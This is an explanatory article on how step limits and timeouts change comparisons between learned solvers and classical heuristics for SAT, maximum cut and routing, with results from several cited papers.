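# Comparing learned solvers with classical heuristics: step limits, timeouts and code speed

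## What does it mean to give two solvers the same budget?

Combinatorial optimisation is the search for the best combination among a finite but enormous number of them, such as the cheapest set of delivery routes or the true-or-false settings that make a long logical formula true. Many such problems are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Practitioners therefore rely on classical heuristics, hand-designed search procedures that look for good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. Since the mid-2010s, machine-learning researchers have been building learned solvers to compete with these heuristics. A learned solver uses a trained model, either alone or inside a conventional search, to solve instances (concrete problems, such as one formula or one set of cities). *Survey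 on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 344 such methods for routing problems alone.

A paper that introduces a learned solver nearly always compares it with a baseline, an existing method that the new one ought to beat. Most of these solvers find better solutions the longer they run, so the researcher has to stop them somewhere. A step budget limits the number of steps each solver may take, where a step is one iteration of the solver's main loop. A timeout limits the elapsed (wall-clock) time instead. The two limits can rank the same two solvers in opposite orders, even though each limit applies equally to both solvers.

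### Four recurring problems

An instance of satisfiability (SAT) is a formula made of clauses, each of which joins a few true-or-false variables, some of them negated, with "or". The solver must find values that make every clause true or, if it can, prove that no such values exist. For example, setting all three variables to true satisfies the formula (x1 or not x2) and (x2 or not x3). Researchers often test on random K-SAT, in which every clause contains K randomly chosen variables, because the number of clauses per variable controls the difficulty. For K = 3, *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that large random formulas stop being satisfiable at 4.267 clauses per variable. The hard instances lie close to this ratio.

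In the maximum-cut problem, a solver is given a graph, a set of vertices with edges between some pairs, and splits the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Every split is legal, so solvers' answers differ only in the size of the cut, which is the number of edges between the groups. In *One Model, Any CSP*, Tönshoff, Kisin and colleagues (2022) tested solvers on Gset, a public collection of graphs with 800 to 10,000 vertices, and scored each one by how far its cut fell short of the best known cut.

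The best-known routing problem is the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest closed tour that visits every city exactly once. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, a fleet of identical vehicles leaves a depot to serve customers with known demands. The goal is to visit each customer exactly once at the lowest total travel cost, without loading any vehicle beyond its capacity.

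Integer programming is the most general of the four. It minimises a linear cost under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The vehicle routing problem becomes an integer program once yes-or-no variables record which vehicle drives which leg. Solvers use branch and bound, which *Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (Bengio, Lodi and Prouvost, 2018) describes as a divide-and-conquer search. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves an easy linear program. If a variable that should be 0 or 1 comes out at 0.4, the solver creates one subproblem with the variable set to 0 and another with it set to 1, and treats each in the same way. It discards any subproblem whose linear program has an optimum worse than the best whole-number solution found so far. If it runs to the end, this procedure proves that its answer is optimal, which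 no heuristic does.

### One step of a local search

Many classical heuristics are local searches, which keep one complete candidate solution and change a small part of it at a time. Yolcu and Póczos (2019) describe such a search for SAT in *Learning Local Search Heuristics for Boolean Satisfiability*. The program assigns random values to all variables and checks whether they satisfy the formula. If they do not, it selects one variable, flips its value and checks again. After a set number of flips without success, it restarts from new random values.

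The solver's skill is in choosing which variable to flip. WalkSAT, a heuristic from the early 1990s that is still a standard baseline, picks a random false clause. With some fixed probability it flips a random variable in that clause; otherwise it flips the variable that would make the fewest true clauses false. Suppose that in the two-clause formula above, x1 is false and x2 and x3 are true. The first clause is then false. Flipping x2 would repair it but break the second clause, whereas flipping x1 repairs it without breaking the second, so unless WalkSAT chooses at random on this step, it flips x1 and is done. The corresponding step for a tour is the 2-opt move, which replaces two edges with two others. For maximum cut, it is moving one vertex to the other group.

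Such steps take very little computation. Near the threshold, a variable in a random 3-SAT formula occurs in about 13 clauses (3 × 4.267), however long the formula is, so the program updates about 13 clauses after a flip.

### Three kinds of learned solver

Learned solvers fall into three kinds, according to how the network and the search divide the work.

*Direct solvers* produce a solution themselves. The pointer network of 2015, which Ba and colleagues list as the first neural routing solver, reads the cities and outputs them one at a time in visiting order. Other routing networks score all possible edges in a single pass, and a simple procedure builds a tour from the scores. NeuroSAT, a network for satisfiability, runs many rounds of internal computation on the formula, and a program then reads off values for the variables.

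*Learned searches* keep the loop of a local search but call a neural network at every step to choose the move. Yolcu and Póczos replaced WalkSAT's selection rule with a graph neural network (GNN), which passes messages along the edges of a graph. Their graph has a node for each variable and each clause, and an edge wherever a variable occurs in a clause. ANYCSP, the solver of Tönshoff and colleagues, also runs a GNN at every step, but it can change any number of variables at once.

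*Advised solvers* are conventional programs that take hints from a network. In *Can Q-Learning with Graph Networks Learn a Generalizable Branching Heuristic*, Kurin, Godil and colleagues (2019) attached a GNN to MiniSat, an exact SAT solver. MiniSat repeatedly picks a variable and a value, works out the consequences and, when it reaches a contradiction, records a new clause that rules it out. The network makes the first picks, up to a cap, and MiniSat's own rule makes the rest. NeuroLKH applies the same idea to routing. A network scores the edges, and LKH, a classical tour improver, uses the scores to decide which edges to try and in what order.

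Bengio and colleagues drew a similar division in 2018 and warned that its classes overlap. For budgets, the useful distinction is how often the network runs, because a network call takes far more computation than a flip. A random 3-SAT formula with 10,000 variables at the satisfiability threshold has about 42,700 clauses, and its graph has about 128,000 edges. To select one flip, a GNN sends messages along all of those edges, usually several times, whereas WalkSAT updates only the roughly 13 clauses that contain the flipped variable. The gap widens as instances grow, because the network's computation scales with the size of the whole formula.

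### Turning steps into seconds

The step cost is the average time one step takes in a given implementation on given hardware. If a solver has step cost *c*, the number of steps *n* it completes in time *t* is

$$n = t / c$$

Tönshoff and colleagues published enough to work it out in one case. On formulas with 10,000 variables and a 20-minute timeout, the classical heuristics all took more than 100 million steps and ANYCSP fewer than 100,000. That puts the classical step cost below 12 microseconds and the learned one above 12 milliseconds, a ratio of at least 1,000. (ANYCSP found the better assignments all the same, with its sweeping steps.)

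Now suppose a learned solver needs *N_L* steps to solve an instance, at cost *c_L* each, and a classical one needs *N_C* steps at cost *c_C*. The learned solver finishes first if *N_L c_L* is less than *N_C c_C*, or, rearranged,

$$\frac{c_L}{c_C} < \frac{N_C}{N_L}$$

The right-hand side is the ratio of time per step at which the two solvers take the same total time. If a network cuts the number of steps a hundredfold, each step can take up to a hundred times as long before the solver becomes slower overall.

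Whether the budget counts steps or time can change which solver does better. Suppose a learned solver needs 10,000 steps of 2 milliseconds each to solve a problem, which takes 20 seconds, while a classical solver needs 1,000,000 steps of 1 microsecond each, which takes 1 second.

| Budget | Solver L | Solver C |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | succeeds after 10,000 steps | stops with a tenth of the steps it needs |
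| 5 seconds | stops after 2,500 of its 10,000 steps | succeeds after 1 second |

Neither result depends on a finely tuned budget. Only L succeeds under any step limit from 10,000 to just under a million, and only C succeeds under any timeout from 1 second to just under 20 seconds. L takes a hundredth as many steps as C, but each step takes 2,000 times as long, so L is 20 times slower overall. To match C's time, L would need either faster code that cuts a step from 2 milliseconds to 100 microseconds or a policy trained to finish in 500 steps.

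The relation assumes that all steps of a solver cost about the same. For advised solvers they do not. If the network runs once, before the search, its cost is a fixed delay *s*, and the solver completes (*t* − *s*)/*c* steps, which barely differs from *t*/*c* on a long run and may be zero on a short one. Kurin and colleagues give the formula for a network that runs at only some steps. Suppose MiniSat alone needs *T* decisions, each followed by propagation (working out the consequences) that takes time *P*. With *K* network calls of duration *I* each, it needs only *T*/*S* decisions. Treating the cost of MiniSat's own selection rule as negligible, as they do, and the times as constant, the network saves time when

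$$K I < \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right) T P$$

A network that halves the number of decisions (*S* = 2) thus saves time only if all its calls together take less than half of MiniSat's original running time. Capping *K* is the obvious way to limit the time spent on calls, and on large instances, where *T* is huge, a few early calls take a negligible share of the running time.

A "step" also differs from solver to solver. Skenderi and colleagues count one step of simulated annealing, a classical heuristic that sometimes accepts worsening moves, as *N* attempted changes of a single variable, where *N* is the number of variables. For NeuroSAT, they count rounds of message passing. On a 256-variable formula, they allow annealing 256,000 steps, or about 65 million attempted changes, and the network 512 rounds. Setting those two counts equal would be meaningless. Even for two classical heuristics, they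 used different step counts. On graph colouring, they allowed annealing 1,000*N* steps and a rival local search 625*N*, choosing the constants so that both had the same maximum running time, so one step of the rival took about 1.6 times as long.

### Measuring what the budget bought

A run of a SAT solver usually either succeeds or fails, while a run on a routing or maximum cut problem produces a solution of some quality. Papers commonly report this quality as the optimality gap, the percentage by which the solution is worse than the best known one. For example, a tour of length 206 has a gap of 3 per cent if the best known tour has length 200. The best known solution often hasn't been proven optimal, and finding a better one increases every gap that earlier papers measured against the old one.

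A single gap or success rate describes a solver at only one budget. An anytime curve covers all budgets by plotting solution quality, or the share of instances solved, against the time or steps spent. In *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, Hoos and Stützle (2013, dating from 1998) argued for such curves for solvers that make random choices, whose running time varies between runs even on the same instance. Their version plots the probability that the solver has succeeded by time *t*. They show that an average alone conveys little. If we know only that a solver's running time has a mean and a standard deviation of 100 seconds, we can guarantee a 99 per cent chance of success only after 1,100 seconds. If we also know that the running times follow an exponential distribution, as they do for several local searches, 460 seconds are enough.

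Hoos and Stützle preferred to plot steps on the horizontal axis, because step counts do not depend on the machine, and to convert them to seconds afterwards with a model of how long each operation takes. On a logarithmic axis, the conversion shifts each solver's curve sideways by the logarithm of its time per step, without changing the curve's shape. In the invented example, L needs a hundredth as many steps as C, which puts its curve two powers of ten to the left. Each of its steps takes 2,000 times as long, so converting to seconds moves its curve 3.3 powers of ten to the right relative to C's. L ends up 1.3 powers of ten behind, the same factor of 20 as before. Curves can also cross on a single axis, with one solver ahead at short budgets and the other at long ones, and then which solver wins depends only on the cutoff.

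The right axis depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Step counts help show which policy chooses better moves, a policy being the rule that turns the current state of the search into the next move, provided a step means the same thing for both solvers. Yolcu and Póczos were comparing policies in this sense. They reported that their learned rule reached solutions in "fewer, although costlier, steps" and did not try to match the best solvers on running time. Which program serves a user better is a separate question, and the answer also depends on the user. Hoos and Stützle distinguish users who can wait as long as necessary, users with a hard deadline, and users for whom a solution loses value the later it comes. L's policy reaches a solution in a hundredth of the moves C needs, but C is still the better choice for anyone with a five-second deadline.

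## What does a step limit measure, and whom does it favour?

A step count does not depend on the machine. Two laboratories that run the same program on the same instances with the same random seed should get the same number of steps, apart from small rounding effects, even if one has a computer ten times as fast. Researchers cannot check a published running time this way. A step count also does not depend on how well the code is written. If a researcher times a Python prototype against a C program that specialists have tuned for years, the difference in running time mostly reflects how the programs were written. Researchers can learn more about the rules that choose the moves by comparing how many moves each program needs.

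Researchers use step limits for classical heuristics too. *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) compares WalkSAT with DOCSAT, a newer local search that also flips one variable at a time. It gives both solvers 1,000 trials of 300*N* flips on a formula with *N* variables.

Another argument for counting steps is that it shows what a learned solver might do on future hardware. Yolcu and Póczos expected progress in specialised processors to make their network faster to run. Nath and Kuhnle (2023), in *Unveiling the Limits of Learned Local Search Heuristics*, argue that a large reduction in steps could reduce running time once such processors arrive.

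The weakness of a step limit is that it doesn't cap the work done in each step. A "local search" whose single step was to run MiniSat to completion would solve every satisfiable formula in that step and beat WalkSAT under any step limit. A neural network that reads the whole formula before each move is a milder case of the same problem.

### Fewer and costlier steps

The solver of Yolcu and Póczos, which later papers call GNNSAT, RLSAT or GnnSLS, runs two rounds of message passing over the formula's graph and then gives every variable a probability of being flipped. Two rounds are the minimum that lets information travel between variables in the same clause. GNNSAT can pick any variable in the formula, while WalkSAT considers only the variables of one false clause. On half of their steps, chosen at random, both solvers instead flip a random variable from a random false clause.

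Yolcu and Póczos trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The network earned a reward only for reaching a satisfying assignment, and the reward shrank with every step it took. Training therefore optimised the quantity that a step limit measures.

They trained a separate network for each of five kinds of formula and generated 50 satisfiable test formulas of each kind. One kind was random 3-SAT, and the other four encoded puzzles about small random graphs, such as colouring 20 vertices with five colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Each solver had 25 runs of at most 750 steps on each formula, and a formula counted as solved if the median run succeeded.

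| Formulas | Median steps, GNNSAT | Median steps, WalkSAT | Solved, GNNSAT | Solved, WalkSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT, 50 variables | 273 | 297 | 84% | 80% |
| Clique | 57 | 182 | 100% | 100% |
| Vertex cover | 115 | 280 | 100% | 96% |
| Graph colouring | 223 | 379 | 88% | 80% |
| Dominating set | 121 | 140 | 100% | 100% |

The network needed fewer steps on all five. Yolcu and Póczos also found that, on the clique formulas, 54 per cent of WalkSAT's non-random flips left the number of false clauses unchanged and 29 per cent reduced it. For the learned rule, 14 per cent left it unchanged and 57 per cent reduced it. They set out to find this difference in behaviour, which a timing experiment could not have shown.

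To match the classical solver's running time, the learned solver would need hardware on which each of its steps takes at most about 3.2 times as long as a classical step on the clique formulas, and about 1.1 times as long on random 3-SAT. These estimates divide the median number of classical steps by the median number of learned steps (182/57 and 297/273).

A 3-SAT formula with 50 variables and 213 clauses has 639 edges in its graph. Two rounds of messages in both directions make 2,556 messages, whereas WalkSAT updates about 13 clauses after a flip. The network therefore does about 200 times as many operations, or 100 times as many if the program runs it only on the half of the steps that need it. This comparison counts a message as no more work than a clause update, although each message is a list of numbers that a small neural network has to compute. A future processor would have to speed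 up network calculations roughly a hundredfold relative to flips before the 8 per cent saving in steps could save any time. Yolcu and Póczos said plainly that their program ran for much longer than WalkSAT.

GNNSAT's lead in steps was itself fragile. Interian and Bernardini (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Heuristics for WalkSAT*, retrained GNNSAT with the published code and raised the limit to ten tries of 10,000 flips. On random 3-SAT with 50 variables, the medians were nearly equal, at 352 flips for GNNSAT and 356 for WalkSAT, but GNNSAT's average was higher, at 985 against 744. An average so far above the median suggests that a minority of runs were very long. A 750-step limit hides these runs, because it records a run that would have taken 9,000 steps as 750. On graph colouring, GNNSAT needed a median of 137 flips against WalkSAT's 442, but on cliques it needed 200 against 176. On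 random 3-SAT with 200 variables, GNNSAT, trained on 50-variable formulas, solved 26 per cent and WalkSAT solved 46.2 per cent.

### Ten thousand steps of ANYCSP

Learned solvers with larger steps are harder to judge this way. ANYCSP, the solver of Tönshoff and colleagues, accepts any problem made of variables, a finite set of values for each, and constraints on their combinations. Its graph has a node for every variable, every value a variable can take, and every constraint. Each edge between a constraint and a value is labelled 1 if choosing that value, with all other variables unchanged, would satisfy the constraint, and 0 otherwise. For example, the clause (x1 or not x2) is false when x1 is false and x2 is true. Its edges to "x1 = true" and "x2 = false" are then labelled 1, because either change would satisfy the clause.

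A step begins with four waves of messages: from values to constraints, back to the values, on to the variables, and back to the values. The network carries a memory of 128 numbers for each value from one step to the next. It then outputs, for each variable, a probability for each of its values, and the program draws new values for all variables at once. Finally, the program recomputes the edge labels. In training, each search lasted only 40 steps, and ANYCSP earned a reward whenever an assignment satisfied more constraints than any earlier one in that search, so it could pass through worse assignments without a penalty.

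Tönshoff and colleagues tested the solvers on satisfiable random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold from SATLIB, a public collection, with 100 formulas at each of five sizes. Each solver ran ten times for 10,000 steps, and the best run counted. PDP, another neural solver, ran only once because it makes no random choices. The table gives the number of formulas solved out of 100.

| Variables | GNNSAT | PDP | WalkSAT | probSAT | ANYCSP |
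|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 87 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 67 | 72 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| 200 | 27 | 57 | 93 | 87 | 97 |
| 250 | 12 | 61 | 87 | 92 | 99 |

(probSAT is a later relative of WalkSAT that picks the variable at random, with better odds for variables whose flip would break fewer clauses.)

Tönshoff and colleagues said they counted steps because the available code for GNNSAT and PDP was slow, and a timeout would have compared "implementation details" instead of what the learned algorithms could do. This is a good reason when comparing the three networks. GNNSAT and ANYCSP both pass messages over the whole graph at every step, so their steps are at least similar in kind. But the step limit also covered WalkSAT and probSAT, and the reason does not apply to them because their code is not slow.

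A step of ANYCSP can do far more than a step of WalkSAT. In 10,000 steps, WalkSAT makes 10,000 flips, or 40 per variable on the largest formulas, which have 250 variables. ANYCSP can redraw all 250 variables at every step, up to 2.5 million new values in a run. A step of ANYCSP also takes more computation. A formula with 250 variables has about 1,065 clauses at the satisfiability threshold, which gives ANYCSP's graph about 6,400 edges between clauses and values. ANYCSP sends messages along all of these edges in both directions at every step, while WalkSAT updates about 13 clauses.

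The speeds that Tönshoff and colleagues report for their other tests give a rough estimate of how long those 10,000 steps take. ANYCSP made 500,000 steps in 20 minutes on general constraint problems with 50 variables, or 2.4 milliseconds per step. WalkSAT took less than 12 microseconds per flip on formulas with 10,000 variables. At these speeds, 10,000 steps take ANYCSP about 24 seconds and WalkSAT less than 0.12 seconds.

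| | Assumed time per step | 10,000 steps | Steps in 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYCSP | 2.4 ms | 24 s | 10,000 |
| WalkSAT | under 12 µs | under 0.12 s | over 2 million |

This calculation mixes three different problems, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The constraint problems have about 23,000 edges, more than three times as many as the 250-variable formulas, so ANYCSP's step on 3-SAT may well have taken less than 2.4 milliseconds. But a graphics processor has an overhead per network call that does not shrink with the graph. Even if each step took only a tenth of the estimated time, ANYCSP would have had twenty times as long as WalkSAT.

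Would WalkSAT have solved the 13 formulas it missed, given the same time? Nobody ran that test, but specialists do not normally stop it so early. The DOCSAT paper's budget of 1,000 trials of 300*N* flips comes to 75 million flips for a formula with 250 variables. The ANYCSP test allowed 100,000. So the table supports the claim that ANYCSP makes better use of 10,000 steps than the other two networks do. It says very little about whether ANYCSP is a better way to solve 3-SAT than WalkSAT. (Its steps can be worth their price, as its timed win on the 10,000-variable formulas showed.)

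Results from two papers can be compared only if the scoring rule is known as well as the step limit, even when the solver is the same. Tönshoff and colleagues and Interian and Bernardini both gave WalkSAT ten runs of 10,000 flips on random 3-SAT with 200 variables near the threshold. It solved 93 per cent of the formulas in the first paper and 46.2 per cent in the second. Different formulas and settings may explain some of the gap, but the scoring probably explains most of it. Tönshoff and colleagues kept the best of the ten runs, while Interian and Bernardini followed the set-up of Yolcu and Póczos, where the median run has to succeed. The effective limit is therefore 100,000 flips under the first rule and much closer to 10,000 under the second.

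### Thirty-two flips

Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, a benchmark of neural SAT solvers, matched the steps of a network and a local search more deliberately, and the result is more lopsided still. Their network was NeuroSAT, which they trained to output satisfying assignments and ran for 32 rounds of message passing. Its opponent was Sparrow, a strong classical local search that flips one variable at a time. To make both solvers produce the same number of candidate assignments, Li and colleagues stopped Sparrow after 32 flips. They then ran it again without a limit, along with CaDiCaL, a leading exact solver. These are the results on their medium-sized random 3-SAT formulas, which have 40 to 200 variables:

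| Solver | Solved | Time per formula |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT, 32 rounds | 41.5% | 0.006 s |
| Sparrow, 32 flips | 1.85% | 0.007 s |
| Sparrow, no limit | 100% | 0.013 s |
| CaDiCaL, no limit | 100% | 0.043 s |

NeuroSAT solved more than twenty times as many formulas as Sparrow under the step limit. Without the limit, Sparrow solved every formula in 13 milliseconds.

With only 32 flips, Sparrow has little chance of solving most formulas in this set, which average 120 variables and 513 clauses. A random assignment makes about one clause in eight false, so Sparrow starts with about 64 false clauses. About 60 variables also start out set differently from any particular solution, and 32 flips can change at most 32 of them. Some formulas have a solution closer to the starting point, and those presumably make up most of the 1.85 per cent that Sparrow solved. On the easy set, where formulas average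 25 variables, Sparrow solved 52 per cent with 32 flips, compared with 81 per cent for NeuroSAT. At both sizes, NeuroSAT can change every variable in a single round.

NeuroSAT and the restricted Sparrow took almost equally long in the table, but these times probably measure different things and so don't make the comparison fair. If one of Sparrow's flips takes about as long as a WalkSAT flip did in the ANYCSP experiments, 32 flips take less than 0.4 milliseconds, which is about a twentieth of the 7 milliseconds in the table. The rest would be start-up time, spent launching the program, reading the formula from disk and building the data structures.

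The other entries fit this reading. Across the benchmark's seven kinds of medium-sized formula, Sparrow's time at 32 flips stays between 6 and 8 milliseconds, although the average number of clauses varies from about 500 to about 2,600. On the easy sets it is 5 or 6 milliseconds. This time therefore looks mostly fixed. The times are rounded to the millisecond, so the split between start-up and search cannot be exact. But if start-up takes about 7 milliseconds, Sparrow's whole unrestricted search on 3-SAT took about 6. That is roughly NeuroSAT's time per formula, and NeuroSAT solved 41.5 per cent of the formulas. NeuroSAT's time is the total for a test set, processed in batches, divided by the number of formulas, so any start-up it includes is spread over thousands of them.

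Li and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind can hardly compete with Sparrow or CaDiCaL, and they suggest using the network's output as a starting point for a classical search. They also explain why more time would not help the network much. In the early rounds it changes many variables and the number of false clauses falls quickly. Later it changes fewer and fewer, and it usually settles on one assignment even if some clauses are still false. After 32 steps, NeuroSAT is therefore near the end of its useful progress, while Sparrow is at the very beginning. Anytime curves plotted against steps would show NeuroSAT ahead at first, but that early lead does not mean it would stay ahead with more steps.

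### A linear model at equal steps

So far the step limit has favoured networks that take large steps. It is better suited to testing whether the network inside a learned local search contributes anything, which is how Nath and Kuhnle used it. They kept the action the same (choose one variable or vertex and switch it) and replaced the network with the simplest model they could think of.

SoftTabu is a learned version of tabu search, a classical heuristic that always makes the best available move, even if that move makes the solution worse, but may not reverse a recent move for a set number of steps. This restriction keeps the search from returning immediately to the solution it has just left. For each variable or vertex, SoftTabu uses a linear formula to calculate a score from how much switching it would improve the solution and how many steps ago it last switched. Reinforcement learning sets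 the formula's coefficients, and the solver switches whatever scores highest.

On SAT, Nath and Kuhnle followed Yolcu and Póczos's evaluation, with 25 runs per formula. They compared SoftTabu with the published results for GNNSAT and with WalkSAT, tuning WalkSAT's probability of a random move for each kind of formula. The table gives median steps, with the share of formulas solved in brackets.

| Formulas | SoftTabu | GNNSAT | WalkSAT, tuned |
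|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT, 50 variables | 185 (96%) | 273 (84%) | 362 (82%) |
| Clique | 42 (100%) | 57 (100%) | 130 (100%) |
| Graph colouring | 77 (99%) | 223 (88%) | 272 (89%) |
| Dominating set | 42 (100%) | 121 (100%) | 89 (100%) |

The linear model has the lowest median in every row. GNNSAT beats it only on the average number of steps for clique formulas (116 against 126). On dominating set formulas, even tuned WalkSAT needs fewer steps than GNNSAT.

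This comparison is flawed because Nath and Kuhnle copied the GNNSAT figures from the original paper, which used 50 formulas of each kind, but ran SoftTabu and WalkSAT on 100 newly generated ones. The two sets probably differed in difficulty, since untuned WalkSAT took a median of 297 steps on the 3-SAT formulas of Yolcu and Póczos and 449 on those of Nath and Kuhnle. A step count is therefore reproducible only if the formulas and the exact version of WalkSAT are supplied with it. If anything, the mismatch puts SoftTabu at a disadvantage. GNNSAT needed 92 per cent as many steps as untuned WalkSAT on its set of formulas, while SoftTabu needed 41 per cent as many on its own set.

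For maximum cut the network was ECO-DQN, a learned local search from 2020. At each step it runs a GNN to choose which vertex to move to the other group. It sees seven numbers per vertex, among them the two that SoftTabu uses. Nath and Kuhnle trained both solvers on random graphs with 200 vertices, in which every pair of vertices has the same chance of an edge. They then tested them on Gset, with five runs per graph and four steps per vertex in each run. Converted to optimality gaps, the averages are:

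| Gset graphs | Tabu search | ECO-DQN | SoftTabu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random, 800 vertices | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Uniform random, 2,000 vertices | 4.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Toroidal (grid-like), 800 vertices | 4.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Toroidal, 2,000 vertices | 8.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Skew (uneven connectivity), 800 vertices | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Skew, 2,000 vertices | 5.1% | 13.6% | 3.5% |

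ECO-DQN stays ahead of SoftTabu by 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points on the uniform random graphs, which it was trained on. It loses to SoftTabu on the other two families, and its gap on the large skew graphs is almost four times SoftTabu's. When Nath and Kuhnle retrained both solvers on skew graphs, ECO-DQN's gap on the large skew graphs fell from 13.6 to 5.5 per cent, still worse than SoftTabu's 3.2. The retrained ECO-DQN also lost its lead on the uniform random graphs. ECO-DQN may do badly on unfamiliar graphs because, in the logs, it keeps moving the same few vertices back and forth, while SoftTabu spreads its moves more evenly.

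None of this was visible on the smaller graphs that the original ECO-DQN work had used. On graphs with up to 200 vertices, ECO-DQN, SoftTabu and plain tabu search all came within about 2 per cent of the best known cuts, and on most sets all three reached them. A step limit cannot separate good policies from mediocre ones if it is generous for every solver or too tight for every solver.

A broader test supports the finding. *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (Nath, 2024) re-ran several popular learned heuristics on graphs from a range of sources. Only one consistently beat tabu search, and several could not beat a naive greedy algorithm. ECO-DQN performed at least as well when linear regression replaced its GNN.

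### When a step is a common unit

SoftTabu does less work per step than GNNSAT or ECO-DQN, because it applies a linear formula where they run a network. Its results against them are therefore safer than they look, since any conversion from steps to seconds would widen its lead. The same reasoning applies to GNNSAT in the ANYCSP test, where it solved 12 of the 250-variable formulas and WalkSAT solved 87. A solver that loses at equal steps and does more work per step also loses on time, unless its code is so much better than its rival's that the comparison measures programming skill.

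When the solver with slower steps wins under a step limit, as ANYCSP did against WalkSAT and NeuroSAT did against Sparrow, we can't tell which would win in equal time without knowing how long each solver's steps take. The same holds for uniform random graphs, the only family on which ECO-DQN leads. Its margin there is about half a percentage point, and SoftTabu could take extra steps while the GNN computes. A step-limited experiment cannot show whether those steps would close the gap.

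A step limit works best for comparing solvers that do the same work per step and differ only in how they choose. Interian and Bernardini's own solver, LearnWSAT, comes close to this when compared with WalkSAT. Like WalkSAT, it picks a random false clause and scores only the variables in that clause, but it uses a linear formula with six coefficients, which takes into account how many true clauses a flip would break and how recently the variable was flipped. The prototype is written in Python and is slower than good SAT solvers, but Interian and Bernardini expect efficient code to bring the time per flip close to WalkSAT's, which is plausible because the formula is so simple. If they are right, timing the prototype against WalkSAT would show only the effect of using Python, and flip counts are more informative. On formulas with 50 variables, LearnWSAT needed a median of 119 flips against WalkSAT's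 356, which would be close to a threefold saving in time if flips took about the same time in both solvers. With coefficients learned on 50 variables, it solved 96 per cent of formulas with 200 variables, against WalkSAT's 46 per cent. On fresh formulas with 500 variables, about half of which should be satisfiable, LearnWSAT solved 36 per cent within 50,000 flips per try and WalkSAT solved 9 per cent.

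The same reasoning applies when comparing two versions of one solver, such as ECO-DQN trained on two families of graphs, where the network architecture and therefore the computation per step stay the same.

When solvers take different kinds of steps, their step limits can be set so that the runs take about equally long. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026) does this in a study of hard random formulas. Its single-flip searches, including WalkSAT and DOCSAT, get 300*N* flips per trial. CaDiCaL, whose steps are decisions followed by propagation, gets 3,000*N* decisions, a limit chosen to give a comparable running time (with some advantage to CaDiCaL). Such limits are effectively a timeout expressed in steps. Anyone can repeat the run with the same limits on another machine, but whether the limits are fair still depends on the programs and computer used to match them.

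Without such a conversion, a solver that takes fewer steps may or may not take less time, and this can depend on instance size. In *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (2025), a network that guides MiniSat made it faster overall on random formulas with 61 to 100 variables. On smaller formulas, plain MiniSat was faster because the network's calls took more time than they saved.

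## What does a timeout measure, and whom does it favour?

A timeout limits a solver's total running time, so researchers do not have to decide what counts as a step, and a designer gains nothing by packing more work into each one. If a network takes a thousand times as long as a heuristic to choose a move, the extra time counts against the same limit.

A timeout also comes close to what a user experiences. A delivery firm whose drivers leave at six needs the best routes its computer can find by six, however many steps that takes. The annual SAT Competition gives each solver 5,000 seconds per formula, and FrontierCO, a recent benchmark for learned solvers, allows an hour per instance. *Guidelines for the Computational Testing of Machine Learning approaches to Vehicle Routing Problems* (Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo, 2021) recommends running every program on the same machine for the same time when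 all the source code is available. In its example, a timed test on vehicle routing instances with 100 to 1,000 customers, the specialised heuristics HGS-CVRP and SISR had average optimality gaps of 0.11 and 0.19 per cent, while OR-Tools, Google's general-purpose package, had 4.01 per cent. Most machine-learning papers had treated OR-Tools as one of the best free solvers, but a learned solver with half the gap of OR-Tools would still be more than ten times as far from the best known routes as either specialised heuristic.

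David Johnson points out in *Comparability*, a set of slides on experimental method, that researchers cannot test algorithms directly. They test code that is supposed to implement the algorithm, compiled with a particular compiler and run on a particular machine. Results under a timeout depend on all of these, so a timeout favours solvers with fast steps and well-written code, which are usually the classical ones. A learned solver can still win if each of its steps makes enough progress.

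### Twenty minutes of MAX-k-SAT

MAX-k-SAT asks for the assignment that leaves the fewest clauses of a *k*-SAT formula false. For *k* = 3, 4 and 5, Tönshoff and colleagues generated 50 random formulas with 10,000 variables and 75,000, 150,000 and 300,000 clauses respectively. They had trained ANYCSP on formulas with 100 variables and never on *k* = 5. They compared it with a version of WalkSAT for this problem and two newer local searches, CCLS and SATLike. Each solver had 20 minutes per formula. The table gives the average number of clauses left false.

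| Solver | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WalkSAT | 2,145 | 1,557 | 1,685 |
| CCLS | 1,567 | 1,323 | 1,316 |
| SATLike | 1,596 | 1,189 | 1,153 |
| ANYCSP | 1,537 | 1,126 | 1,103 |
| ANYCSP, one variable per step | 1,697 | – | 1,498 |

ANYCSP left 2 to 5 per cent fewer clauses unsatisfied than the best classical solver in each column, and it took less than a thousandth as many steps as any classical search.

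The last row shows that the win came from drawing new values for more than one variable per step. Tönshoff and colleagues trained a second version with the same network and rewards, but let it draw a new value for only one variable per step. This version lost to SATLike by 6 per cent on *k* = 3 and by 30 per cent on *k* = 5.

Both versions send messages over the same graph, which for *k* = 5 has 3 million edges between clauses and values, so their steps should take about equally long. ANYCSP made about 60,000 steps in the 20 minutes, or one every 20 milliseconds. At each step the network computes scores for all 10,000 variables, but the restricted version changes only one variable before computing them all again. In 60,000 steps it can change each variable six times on average, while a classical search with 100 million flips can change each one 10,000 times.

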